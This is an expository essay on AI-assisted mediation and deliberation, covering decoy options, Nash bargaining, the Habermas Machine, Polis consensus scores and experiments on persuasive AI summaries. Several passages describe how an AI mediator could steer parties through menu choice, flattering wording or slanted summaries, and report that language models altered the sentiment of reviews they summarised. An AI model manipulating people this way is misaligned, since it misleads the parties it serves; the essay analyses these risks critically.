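A decoy is an option that hardly anyone wants but that makes another option look better. In *Predictably Irrational* (2008), Ariely describes offering students a magazine subscription. Given a choice between the online edition for $59 and the print and online editions together for $125, 32% took the pair. When he added the print edition alone, also for $125, nobody chose it, but 84% took the pair. Later attempts to produce this effect have often failed. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found it mainly when people compared numbers and not when they saw or tried the products. Yang and Lynn (2014) made 91 attempts and got a reliable effect in only 11.

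A table of water shares and pipeline costs is the kind of numerical comparison in which decoys have worked. In the reservoir dispute, S could be a decoy for Q. It is worse than Q for both towns, but it gives B more than P does and gives A more than R does. S may therefore make Q, but not P or R, look better to a councillor who weighs her own town's gain against the other's. Discarding dominated deals, which are worse for both sides than some other deal, removes S and any other decoy of this kind.

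### Adding to the list and listing everything

If the parties can add deals, the mediator can no longer hide one that they already know about. When it offers only P, town B can add Q, and town A may respond with a deal between the two. This safeguard is easy to add, but it helps most when both towns can work out alternatives. The small town without engineers might never discover that a different pipeline route makes Q possible. It could also be reluctant to propose Q if doing so would reveal how little it would settle for.

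The mediator could instead follow a rule of listing every undominated deal, here P, Q and R. It then cannot choose between P and R on the towns' behalf, which removes the 30-point swing. Both towns accepted P at once when it was the only deal listed, but with all three listed, A wants P and B wants R, so they return to bargaining. Some agreements reached from a short menu may depend on the parties not seeing what else they could have had.

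The towns could break this deadlock without any argument if each struck out the deal it likes least. A strikes R, B strikes P, and Q remains. However, the result depends on which deals the mediator lists. Suppose it leaves out R and adds P2, a slight variation on P worth 68 points to A and 42 to B. A strikes Q, B strikes P, and P2 remains, so A gets 68 points instead of 55. All three deals on this list are genuine and undominated. To prevent this, the towns would need a rule about how different the deals must be, or a guarantee that each side gets some options it supports, like those researchers have developed for lists of statements.

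A complete list also depends on how accurately the mediator estimates the parties' priorities. Suppose it estimates that Q is worth 39 points to town B when the true figure is 55. P would then seem to beat Q for both towns, and the mediator would drop Q by mistake. A safer version of the rule would keep the discarded deals in an appendix, with the scores that led the mediator to discard them.

The list of possible agreements can also be very long. Chalamish and Kraus give the example of a job interview in which the two sides negotiate over salary, a company car, promotion, a pension and working hours. Each issue has between two and four possible answers, which makes 216 different agreements. Many would be dominated, but dozens could remain, and if the towns can divide the cost of a pipeline to the nearest dollar, nobody could read the whole list.

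The evidence that long menus put people off is weaker than it once seemed. Iyengar and Lepper's *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000) describes a well-known experiment at a tasting table in a shop. Thirty percent of the customers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) argued that large assortments still cause trouble when the options are hard to compare or people are unsure what they want. Both conditions are likely in a dispute over water.

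If the list is too long, the mediator has to shorten it or put the best deals at the top, which gives the mediator back the power that listing every deal was supposed to remove. Random order avoids deliberately favouring a deal, but whichever deal comes first may still have an advantage. In an election, these effects can average out over many ballots with different orders. Two mayors reading the same list see only one order, so the mediator would do better to give each councillor a different one. Even then, the list must be short enough to read to the end.

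### Choosing by a published rule

The alternative is to rank the deals by a formula that everyone can see. The best-known formula, from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), subtracts each party's no-deal outcome from what the party would get, then multiplies the gains. For P, town A gains 40 points and town B gains 10, so the product is 400. Q scores 25 times 25, or 625. R also scores 400, and S scores 15 times 15, or 225. The mediator would put Q first. AutoMed works this way, and Chalamish and Kraus prove that its suggestions are Nash solutions, although it has to estimate the values from the parties' rankings.

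With a published formula, the mediator can't simply favour the deal it likes. But somebody has to choose the formula and its inputs, and small changes to either can change which deal wins.

| Rule | P | Q | R | S | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the gains | 400 | 625 | 400 | 225 | Q |
| Add the gains | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | P, Q and R tie |
| Multiply, counting A's gain twice | 16,000 | 15,625 | 4,000 | 3,375 | P |
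| Multiply, with A's no-deal outcome at 50 | 200 | 125 | A refuses | A refuses | P |

Multiplying the gains treats the towns as equals. If town A has twice as many people as town B, A's mayor may say that A's gain should count twice, in which case P narrowly beats Q. B's mayor will reply that a treaty is between towns, not people, and arithmetic can't settle which of them is right.

Adding the gains, which seems even simpler, requires a point for A to mean the same as a point for B. If B scored its outcomes on a scale twice as long, its gains would double and R would come first, even though neither town's wishes had changed. Doubling one town's scale doesn't change the ranking under Nash's method, because it doubles every product.

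It is sensitive to the no-deal outcome instead. Town A needs only to persuade the mediator that it could manage without an agreement, perhaps because it has new wells. Once the mediator puts A's no-deal outcome above 45 points, P overtakes Q. If the wells are real, some people would say that A deserves the better deal because it needs a deal less, while others would call that rewarding the stronger side. But A's mayor may be exaggerating, and if the towns keep their priorities confidential, B can check only its own half of the calculation.

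The towns can at least agree on the formula before anyone calculates the scores. But they already know roughly who is bigger and who has wells, so each can guess which formula would suit it.

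## Draft statements that a group ranks and revises

A list of deals works well when the parties can put a value on each one. Often they need to agree on a text instead, such as a joint statement on how two towns will ration water in a drought, and nobody can list every possible wording. A mediator can then write a draft, ask the parties what is wrong with it and revise it, without defending it.

Human mediators call this the one-text procedure, which Fisher and Ury popularised in *Getting to Yes* (1981). The mediator asks each side about its interests, writes a draft that commits neither of them, and asks both to criticise it. The mediator revises the draft as far as possible and only then asks each side for a yes or no. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators wrote about 23 drafts in 13 days before Egypt and Israel agreed. President Carter recommended the last draft, and the United States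 had aid to offer, so the drafting alone doesn't explain the agreement.

Criticising a draft commits a party to very little. If the mayor of town B objects to a clause, she reveals a concern but doesn't make a concession. But both sides spend their time reacting to the mediator's text, so the mediator has a good deal of influence over what they discuss.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, automated a similar procedure for small groups discussing politics. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works as follows:

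1. Each member of a group, usually of five people, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion was 65 words long.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second, much smaller model predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the candidates.
4. Software treats the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
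5. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of it, and the system produces revised statements in the same way.
7. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to each other. If someone objects to a statement, the system rewrites the statement but doesn't reply to the objection. But the statements are paragraphs of free text that can include reasons, and the researchers had participants rate the quality of the argument in each. The Habermas Machine is therefore closest to the third design on the ladder for the two towns, options with reasons, and is not strictly a restricted mediator.

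The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one wins, but sometimes no statement does. Suppose nine residents rank statements K, L and M. Four rank them K, L, M, three rank them L, M, K, and two rank them M, K, L. Then K beats L by 6 to 3, L beats M by 7 to 2, and M beats K by 5 to 4.

To break the circle, the method compares chains of victories, each only as strong as its narrowest victory. The chain from K through L to M has a strength of 6, while M's direct victory over K has a strength of 5. K's direct victory over L has a strength of 6, while the chain from L through M to K has a strength of 5. K wins because it has the stronger chain against both L and M.

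The researchers chose the Schulze method because near-copies of a statement don't split the vote, which matters when a model writes 16 candidates on the same question. In the reservoir dispute, where each town struck out one deal, adding a near-copy of deal P to the list changed which deal survived. The Schulze method isn't vulnerable to this, but whoever writes the candidates can still influence the outcome by choosing which options to include, as with any menu.

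The method is less useful when there are only two parties. Town A prefers P to Q and Q to R, while town B has the opposite order, so every pairwise comparison is a tie. If all the residents voted together and A had more of them, P would win, even though it is B's last choice. The Habermas Machine is meant to find a statement that a group broadly supports, but a mediator needs one that every party accepts.

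### The 2024 experiments

The research involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited online. To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the system's statements 56% of the time and the human mediators' 44%. They knew that an algorithm had produced statements for them.

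The system's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters rated them clearer and more informative. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

This comparison had no critique stage. In three other cohorts, with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether this was only because they had put more work into the revised statement, the researchers ran a further experiment in which some of the new statements came from a version of the system that hadn't seen the critiques. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that drew on the critiques, so the criticism itself seems to have improved the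 drafts.

The researchers measured division by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. After groups discussed a question through the Habermas Machine, their scores rose by an average of 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three cohorts. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so these increases are equivalent to about one person changing sides in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

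Division did not change in a control condition where 372 participants rated the other members' opinions instead of group statements, which suggests that reading each other's opinions isn't enough to make people converge. These participants didn't write critiques either, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading a common draft from the effect of working on one.

The researchers also estimated how much weight minority opinions had in the group statements. To do this, they used a model that turns text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques increased their influence.

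Yet the majority grew more often than the minority did, in 29% to 32% of discussions compared with 20% to 26%. Minority opinions can lose support even after a draft gives them extra weight.

The researchers repeated the procedure in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people whose age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics matched the country's population, and again found less division after the discussions. On five of the nine questions, opinion moved in a consistent direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert testimony, and the Habermas Machine can't check facts, so a draft could repeat a mistake that several members had made.

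### What the simulated election adds

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election, meaning the predicted rankings and the vote that combines them, did the most to produce statements that people strongly endorsed. They tested this through ablation, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see how much worse it does. The ablations also covered the extra training that taught the larger model to write group statements, so this training apparently mattered less.

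This result is encouraging for a mediator that doesn't argue, because it suggests that the system succeeded mainly by writing many drafts and finding one the members would accept, rather than by arguing better for a draft it had already chosen.

But the second model was trained on people's rankings of earlier statements, so it gives high scores to any feature that leads people to rank a statement highly. That could be fair compromise, or flattering or persuasive wording. Length was one such feature, since people ranked longer statements higher. The ablation shows that the selection matters, but not which qualities the system selects for.

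A study of a more recent system suggests that an election among drafts is not enough on its own. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion, may propose a group statement and ranks all the statements. The winner is then chosen by the Schulze method. The researchers used ten of the site's deliberations to compare this process with nine other ways of writing a statement. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents' views and how ready it was to put into practice.

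| How the statement was produced | Beat a plain one-step summary (judge 1 / judge 2) | Readiness for practice, from 1 to 5 (judge 1 / judge 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes a plain summary | 50% / 50% (by definition) | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model writes a summary and is told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents write the candidates and rank them | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes 15 varied candidates and agents rank them | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |

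The last design is the most like the Habermas Machine, and it did worse than a plain summary according to both judges. The researchers had told the model to write drafts that took distinct policy directions, which may have left the election with few that many agents could support.

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly specific, because naming a deadline or a budget loses supporters. The first judge's verdicts support this, but the second judge found the specific summary nearly as representative as the agents' winner. The study covered only ten deliberations and used no human judges, so the trade-off is plausible but unproven.

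If this process favors vague statements, that is a bigger problem for mediation than for political discussion. Two towns negotiating over water might both endorse "a fair share of the water for everyone", but that isn't specific enough to plan a pipeline. The draft eventually has to specify how much water each town gets, and their endorsement of the vague version is little evidence of whether they will accept the figure.

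### Agreement without advocacy

The Habermas Machine's designers trained it only to write statements that people would endorse, and it did not argue with participants. Groups still ended up closer together. Participants' opinions also changed, so the result does not show that a mediator can find agreement without persuading anyone. The more a person endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected what others in the group had thought at the start. In two-thirds of the discussions, participants chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of their current view.

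Some of this convergence is desirable, since five people who read a fair account of each other's reasons may reasonably change their minds. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement had beaten the system's, so the effect may come from the drafting process rather than any special skill of the AI.

Some of the persuasion could still come from the wording. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and his co-authors, reading a 200-word persuasive message changed opinions, and the Habermas Machine's statements are more than half that length. Those statements weren't written to favour one side, and the Habermas Machine's researchers checked them for slant. Groups whose statements leaned toward the majority did not move toward it significantly more than other groups. In the citizens' assembly, groups with more statements on the "agree" side moved slightly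 further in that direction, but the difference could easily be chance (p = .15). These tests give no good evidence of bias, though they could have missed a modest effect.

They also measured only whether a statement leaned toward one answer. Two drafts of deal Q for the reservoir could have the same terms but different wording. One might read, "Each town receives half the water and pays half the cost of the pipeline." The other might add, "This honours the sacrifices that town B's farmers made in the last drought." The second draft may win over B's council by appealing to pride, and a model trained on people's rankings would learn to write such sentences if they raised a draft's ranking. A designer can reduce this influence by having the system put the terms in fixed fields, separate from any preamble, and asking the towns to approve only the fields.

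An AI system can help people talk without changing their opinions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that suggested messages to one person in a divisive online conversation. The other person found the conversation better, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy. The assistant did not draft a common text, so the study doesn't show that a group can settle on one without anyone changing their opinion.

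A direct test would give some groups a draft chosen for predicted endorsement and others a plain list of the same terms, then compare both agreement and changes of opinion. Until someone runs this test, the Habermas Machine is good evidence that a mediator can work without rebuttals, but much weaker evidence that it can work without persuasion. Its participants also risked nothing by endorsing a statement, unlike residents of a town that has to pay for a pipeline.

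### A statement for every large group

A single statement may hide a disagreement that the parties need to see. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) have a language model write a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict each other. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually starts with a fixed list of candidates, but here the candidates are all the statements anyone could write on the subject.

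Roughly, the researchers guarantee that any large enough group with a shared view gets a statement for it. Suppose 100 residents of the two towns want a slate of five statements, so the process assigns 20 residents to each. Suppose also that 20 farmers would all rate the statement "no cuts to irrigation in July" at least 4 out of 5. The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, is that at least one of these farmers gets a statement he would rate 4 or higher. This is weaker than it may sound, because the other 19 could all get statements they rate lower.

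The process first asks the model for a statement that 20 residents like as much as possible, which means maximising the 20th-highest rating. It assigns this statement to the 20 residents who rate it highest, then repeats the search with the rest.

The proof starts from the first time the process sets aside any of the farmers. All 20 were still available then, so the model could have chosen their irrigation statement, whose 20th-highest rating is at least 4. The statement it chose must have a 20th-highest rating at least as high, so everyone assigned to it, including any farmer among them, rates it at least 4.

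This assumes that the model can find the best possible statement and predict exactly how each resident would rate it, which no real model can do. The researchers therefore tested the process on abortion policy. They wrote five statements from the opinions of 100 Americans and showed them to 100 others, matching each person to one statement. Of the second group, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. That is striking for such a divisive subject, but it doesn't show whether people could live with each other's statements.

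In a sequel, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) allow for a model that makes mistakes and prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. A group has to be larger before it has a claim, and the statement it gets can fall further short of the one it wanted. The process works without anyone knowing how large the errors are, so the residents can't tell how much protection they have unless someone measures the errors.

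The sequel also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. Suppose nine people hold one opinion, a tenth holds the opposite, and the slate can contain up to 100 words. A slate with ten words for each opinion would satisfy a weaker guarantee but make the two opinions look equally common. The balanced version gives the majority's opinion 90 words. Such proportions suit a public consultation better than a mediation, because in a mediation a small town can refuse an agreement just as a large one can.

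The guarantee depends only on how people rate the statements, so a calm sentence and an inflammatory one count as equally good if the farmers rate them the same. When several statements tie, the formal definition lets the model choose any of them. A mediator could therefore always choose the tied statement that makes one side sound unreasonable and still satisfy the guarantee.

The process does not favour compromise either. If the two towns used it to list deals, and their points were comparable, a list of one would contain Q, because the lower of Q's two scores is higher than any other deal's lower score. With a list of two, each town has a claim to its favourite, so the process would list P and R and leave out Q. The longer list would protect B from a menu that contained only P, but the compromise would have to come from another source.

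### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some critics object to the aim of the Habermas Machine more than to its methods. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites Volpe's 2025 argument that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, which requires people to be free to reason and speak for themselves. Volpe also noted that Habermas himself did not argue that deliberation should be structured to end in consensus. Other critics cited by Zaghouani point out that choosing what to maximise, which data to train on and how to count votes already implies a view of what deliberation is for.

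Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in the original study. They argued that a group statement can describe the range of opinions instead of expressing a single view. People may endorse it because they think it is the fair result of a discussion, even if they still disagree with each other, and the shared account can inform later decisions.

This is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it makes the endorsement figures harder to interpret. If people endorse a text because it describes their disagreement fairly, their endorsement isn't evidence that they agree about what to do. The change in their positions is stronger evidence of agreement, but that change was smaller.

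The objection is weaker in a dispute like the one over the reservoir, where the towns came to the mediator because they want a deal and can divide the water without sharing a view of fairness. It matters more when walking away is a sensible choice. A system trained to raise endorsement isn't rewarded for writing "these two groups should not sign anything yet", though a party that would do better in court may need that advice.

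*Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a deliberation. Tessler and colleagues also acknowledged in 2026 that people who never meet may not build the trust they need to carry out what they agreed. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany in which respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, though they had not seen what such a system produces.

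### Tracing and contesting a draft

When a draft is presented as a group's view, members need a way to find out where its sentences came from and to object to them. Zaghouani proposes linking each clause to the contributions behind it. The software would first look for contributions that resemble the clause. Because two texts can be similar without one having influenced the other, it would then remove a contribution, generate the statement again and check whether the clause changes. A participant could ask what her opinion had affected, or why a particular clause was there. Each draft would also need a line listing unresolved conflicts.

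Zaghouani illustrates this with an invented discussion of city transport among 200 people, 12 of whom want better access for disabled passengers. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles, their main point. The software flags the weak match, one of the 12 people challenges the clause, and the system offers three new wordings to choose from. Each participant would normally get only three challenges per round, to stop people from flooding the system, but members of under-represented groups would get more. The 12 would get about five each under the proposed formula. If a fifth of the active participants objected to a draft, the group would have to reconsider it. Nobody has yet tested the framework.

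Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants inspect the system's earlier predictions of how they would rank each statement. If the system wrongly predicts that the mayor of town B would put deal P first, she could correct it before the vote. The system could also ask her a question when its prediction is uncertain. This would help most with people whose opinions the model tends to get wrong, such as those who write in a dialect or a second language.

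For large groups, the same researchers propose working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, the tables would form ten clusters, and the system would look for a common statement at each level. Everyone could then compare their table's statement with their cluster's. But a view held by two people at every table would be a minority view at all 100 tables, and could disappear at the first stage even though 200 residents hold it. Under Fish and her co-authors' guarantee, a group of 200 would be large enough to claim one statement on a slate of five.

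A right to object may also go unused. Users of Habermolt can edit or withdraw anything their agents submit, and the site emails them every week with an action to review. Yet of the 91 users who had an opinion written by an agent the site hosted, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but the agents' opinions were not very individual. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions agents had written on their own initiative began with the same phrase.

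A town council has more reason to check a settlement than a website's users have to check an opinion, but a designer can also build checking into the process. The Habermas Machine asked every member for criticism as a regular step instead of offering an optional button, and minority views gained weight in the revised drafts. A mediator for the two towns could likewise require each council to name the clause it likes least before a draft goes to a vote.

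## Position maps and summaries of what people said

The most restricted design on the ladder for the two towns only shows people where they stand in relation to everyone else, without writing a draft or listing deals. This can still help, because people in a dispute often misjudge each other. If town B's residents think everyone in town A wants to keep all the water, they have little reason to negotiate. Seeing what A's residents actually think might give them one.

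*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes between AI that discovers agreement among the positions people already hold and AI that generates it by writing a statement for them. The Habermas Machine generates agreement, while a map is supposed only to discover it, though somebody still has to decide how to draw the map. The paper cites research from 2025 in which accurate displays of opinion increased agreement between supporters of different parties and their willingness to act together.

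### How Polis draws a map

The best-known mapping tool is Polis, open-source software for public consultations. According to Participedia's *Polis*, its creators were responding to the difficulties of large-scale communication in Iran's Green movement and Occupy Wall Street, and they opened the code in 2016 after requests from Taiwan's government. It works as follows:

1. The convener, who runs the consultation, writes some opening statements, or seeds.
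2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can't reply to a statement, but they can add their own, in up to 140 characters.
3. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement.
4. It reduces the table to two dimensions, so that each participant becomes a point on a map, usually close to people who voted the same way.
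5. It sorts the points into groups.
6. It scores each statement for agreement across the groups and also picks out statements that set each group apart.

The fourth step uses principal component analysis to find the combinations of statements on which votes vary most. If the residents of the two towns disagreed most about who should pay for the pipeline, and second most about irrigation, those two disagreements would roughly become the axes of the map. The fifth step uses k-means clustering. The software places a centre for each group, assigns every participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

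Most of the table of votes is usually empty. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis consultations that each had a single clear voting period. The median consultation had 332 participants, 128 statements and 10,449 votes. A consultation with those figures would have no vote in about three-quarters of its cells. Polis fills the gaps with averages (Grossi, 2026, *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*), so a resident's position on the map is partly an estimate. Grossi also points out that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no answers and that the groups can fit some people badly.

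### The score for agreement across groups

A list of the most popular statements can leave out the views of a large minority. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) gives the example of a consultation in which 51% of people agree with one set of statements and 49% with another. Only the first set would appear on the list.

Polis therefore also calculates what its developers call group-informed consensus, which The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines. For each group, the software adds one to the number of people who agreed and two to the number who voted, then divides the first figure by the second. It multiplies the results for all the groups:

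score = (agree₁ + 1) / (votes₁ + 2) × (agree₂ + 1) / (votes₂ + 2) × …

The added numbers set a group's value at one-half before anyone in it has voted and keep a few early votes from producing extreme results.

Suppose 80 residents of town A and 20 of town B vote on two statements, and the software puts each town in its own group. Statement X is "Town A should keep its present share of the water", and statement Y is "Everyone should pay for the pipeline by the litre".

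| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Product of the percentages | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Y | 65% | 60% | 64% | 0.39 | 0.38 |

X wins a simple vote, but Y scores about three times as high as X across groups. The cross-group score gives B's 20 residents as much weight as A's 80, which suits mediation because B can refuse a deal even though it is the smaller group. A high score still doesn't amount to consent, since two-fifths of B's residents did not agree with Y and B's council might reject it.

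Polis also looks for statements that represent each group. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), Polis measures how much more likely a group's members are than everyone else to vote a certain way. A's residents are nine times as likely as B's to agree with X, but hardly more likely to agree with Y. An accurate report would therefore begin with X if it opened with the representative statements, making the towns look far apart, but with Y if it opened with the consensus score.

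### What the designer and convener decide

The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that the score depends on the groups. The groups depend on how people voted on all the statements, so a convener can influence them by choosing what to ask about.

Seeds mostly about irrigation may separate A's farmers from its households, while seeds mostly about boating and fishing on the reservoir may produce a group of boaters and a group of anglers, each with 40 people from A and ten from B. To see the effect, suppose that 60% of every group supports a new statement Z, "An independent engineer should measure the water every month", and that all of A's 40 households agree with Y but only 12 of its 40 farmers do. Suppose also that each town's votes otherwise split evenly between the groups.

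| Groups on the map | X | Y | Z | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A and town B | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.35 | Y |
| A's households, A's farmers and town B | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.21 | Z |
| Boaters and anglers from both towns | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | X |

Each map has a different winner, even though nobody's vote on X, Y or Z changes. On the map of boaters and anglers, the best common ground appears to be the statement which 90% of B's voters don't support. A mediator can avoid this problem more easily than a public consultation, because the mediator already knows who the parties are. It can calculate the score by town and use the discovered groups only as extra information, for example to show A's council that its farmers and households disagree.

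In Gelauff's data, conveners wrote a median of 23 seed statements before opening a consultation, and in the median consultation these made up 17.6% of the final statements. But participants disagreed with the seeds more often than with each other's statements (29.4% of votes compared with 17.0%), so the seeds may have a disproportionately large effect on how people are divided into groups. Seeds are also most of what participants can vote on at the start. In the largest consultation, run by the German political movement Aufstehen with 33,547 participants, 26% of the responses arrived within 24 hours.

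Moderators then decide which of the participants' statements to keep. They rejected about 45% of statements across the consultations that Gelauff could classify, though the typical consultation had a lower rate. Polis doesn't tell people whether a moderator has accepted their statement. Rejected statements that had already collected votes got less agreement and more passes than other statements, but not significantly more disagreement. This would be consistent with moderators mostly removing confusing or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular ones, but there is no such evidence for statements they rejected before anyone could vote.

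A less visible choice is which statement each participant sees next. Polis shows statements with higher priority more often, and new statements, statements that separate the groups and statements people agree with get higher priority. If two statements separate the groups equally well, one with ten agreements has 121 times the priority of one with ten disagreements. (The smoothed agreement rates are 11/12 and 1/12, and the formula squares their ratio of 11.) With 30 votes each, the ratio is 961. If both towns rejected the statement "We should wait for rain and do nothing", few people would see it after the first votes, although shared rejection is also a form of agreement.

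Gelauff found that from March 2025 to July 2026, a bug made the software give all statements the same priority instead of following this formula. He could discover the bug because the code is public, but a resident looking at the map could not have noticed it.

The developers also limit the number of groups to between two and five, so the software would normally divide even a population that broadly agrees. Of 114 consultations with a reported number of groups, 85 had two. The software updates the map as votes arrive, starting each calculation from the previous result, so the final groups can depend on the order of the votes. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, he got the same number in 70 of 112 consultations, a higher number in 33 and a lower one in nine. He says conveners should do their own analysis after voting ends, but does not claim that his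 numbers are better. In a mediation, the two towns could agree on the method of analysis beforehand and both run it on the same votes.

### What maps have achieved

vTaiwan, a public consultation process in Taiwan, is the most frequently cited user of Polis. It used the software in a consultation on how to regulate Uber, alongside several other tools for participation. The case shows that a map can be part of a process on a real dispute over regulation. It can't show what the map contributed, because nobody ran the same consultation without one. Similarly, organisers of Austria's 2022 climate assembly ran five Polis consultations with more than 5,000 people in parallel with its meetings, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

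*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a later field study that measured opinions directly. At a vTaiwan event on AI policy, participants discussed the five statements that had most divided people on Polis. The researchers' index of consensus rose slightly for most statements, for example from 0.44 to 0.47 for the statement that AI developers must be accountable for harm caused by AI content. Only 30% of participants changed their opinion on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. Because participants also talked to each other, the discussion may account for the whole change, and the map may have helped mainly by identifying which statements to discuss.

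Most Polis participants also don't see the finished map unless they come back later. The median first session in Gelauff's data lasted about four minutes, and only 8.5% of participants are known to have returned for another. The true figure could be higher because the software doesn't track identity well.

Randomised experiments give better evidence, but there are few of them. Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, used a nationally representative sample to compare three ways of reducing a consultation to a few comments. Participants consistently felt that a method inspired by social choice theory represented their concerns better than Polis's groups did. This suggests Polis's method isn't the best way to pick comments, though the trial didn't compare any of the methods with having no summary.

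*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested a map of people's support for policies. An AI interviewer talked with people for about 45 minutes about their lives and three policies on work, including a higher minimum wage. A language model then predicted from each interview how strongly the person would support a policy, and the software used that prediction to place them on the map. Users could click on a person's figure to read and hear parts of their interview.

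The researchers randomly assigned 181 participants to give an interview or not, and to explore the map or not. Everyone saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored the map reported more trust and a better understanding of others, and considered the decisions more legitimate, but their support for the policies did not change. They did not consistently become more curious about the others or more willing to engage with them, partly because seeing different views sometimes emphasised the divisions.

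This is the closest thing to evidence that a display can improve relations between people who disagree without persuading them about the issue. But the display also made them more accepting of decisions they opposed, which is good only if the decision was fair. If a mediator used the same recordings to make town B more comfortable with a bad deal, a survey would show the same increase in trust. The software also had users look at three profiles that an algorithm had chosen to represent different positions, so it still controlled some of what they saw. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the map and how much from hearing people talk about their lives. Neither trial compared a map with a consensus statement of the kind the Habermas Machine writes.

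### Summaries that change opinions

Few people will read 128 statements, so someone has to label the groups and write a report. Language models increasingly do this work, which brings free text back into a design meant to exclude it. A summary can change what readers think even though it isn't supposed to argue.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results on debated health topics. The pages had an AI summary emphasising benefits, one emphasising harms, or no summary. Both kinds of summary moved readers' attitudes toward the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with people who saw no summary. The summaries emphasising harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, by slightly more than a fifth of a standard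 deviation, while those emphasising benefits had no significant effect on either.

A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but not intentions or policy support. The summaries of benefits persuaded people more if they knew less about the topic. A council without an engineer could likewise be more easily swayed by a summary of what residents think about pipeline safety.

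The researchers made these summaries one-sided on purpose, so the experiment measures the influence of a slanted summary, not how often models write one. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* covers research on both questions. In 26.5% of cases, language models changed the sentiment of the product reviews they summarised, for example from negative to positive. An earlier version of the research, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reported a rate of 21.86%.

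The researchers then had 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. The university describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or an increase of about 62%. The researchers picked examples in which the summary had drastically changed the framing, so the effect is not typical. The models were mostly small, and the one commercial model, GPT-3.5, is old. Current models may change the sentiment less often, but this result suggests what can happen when they do.

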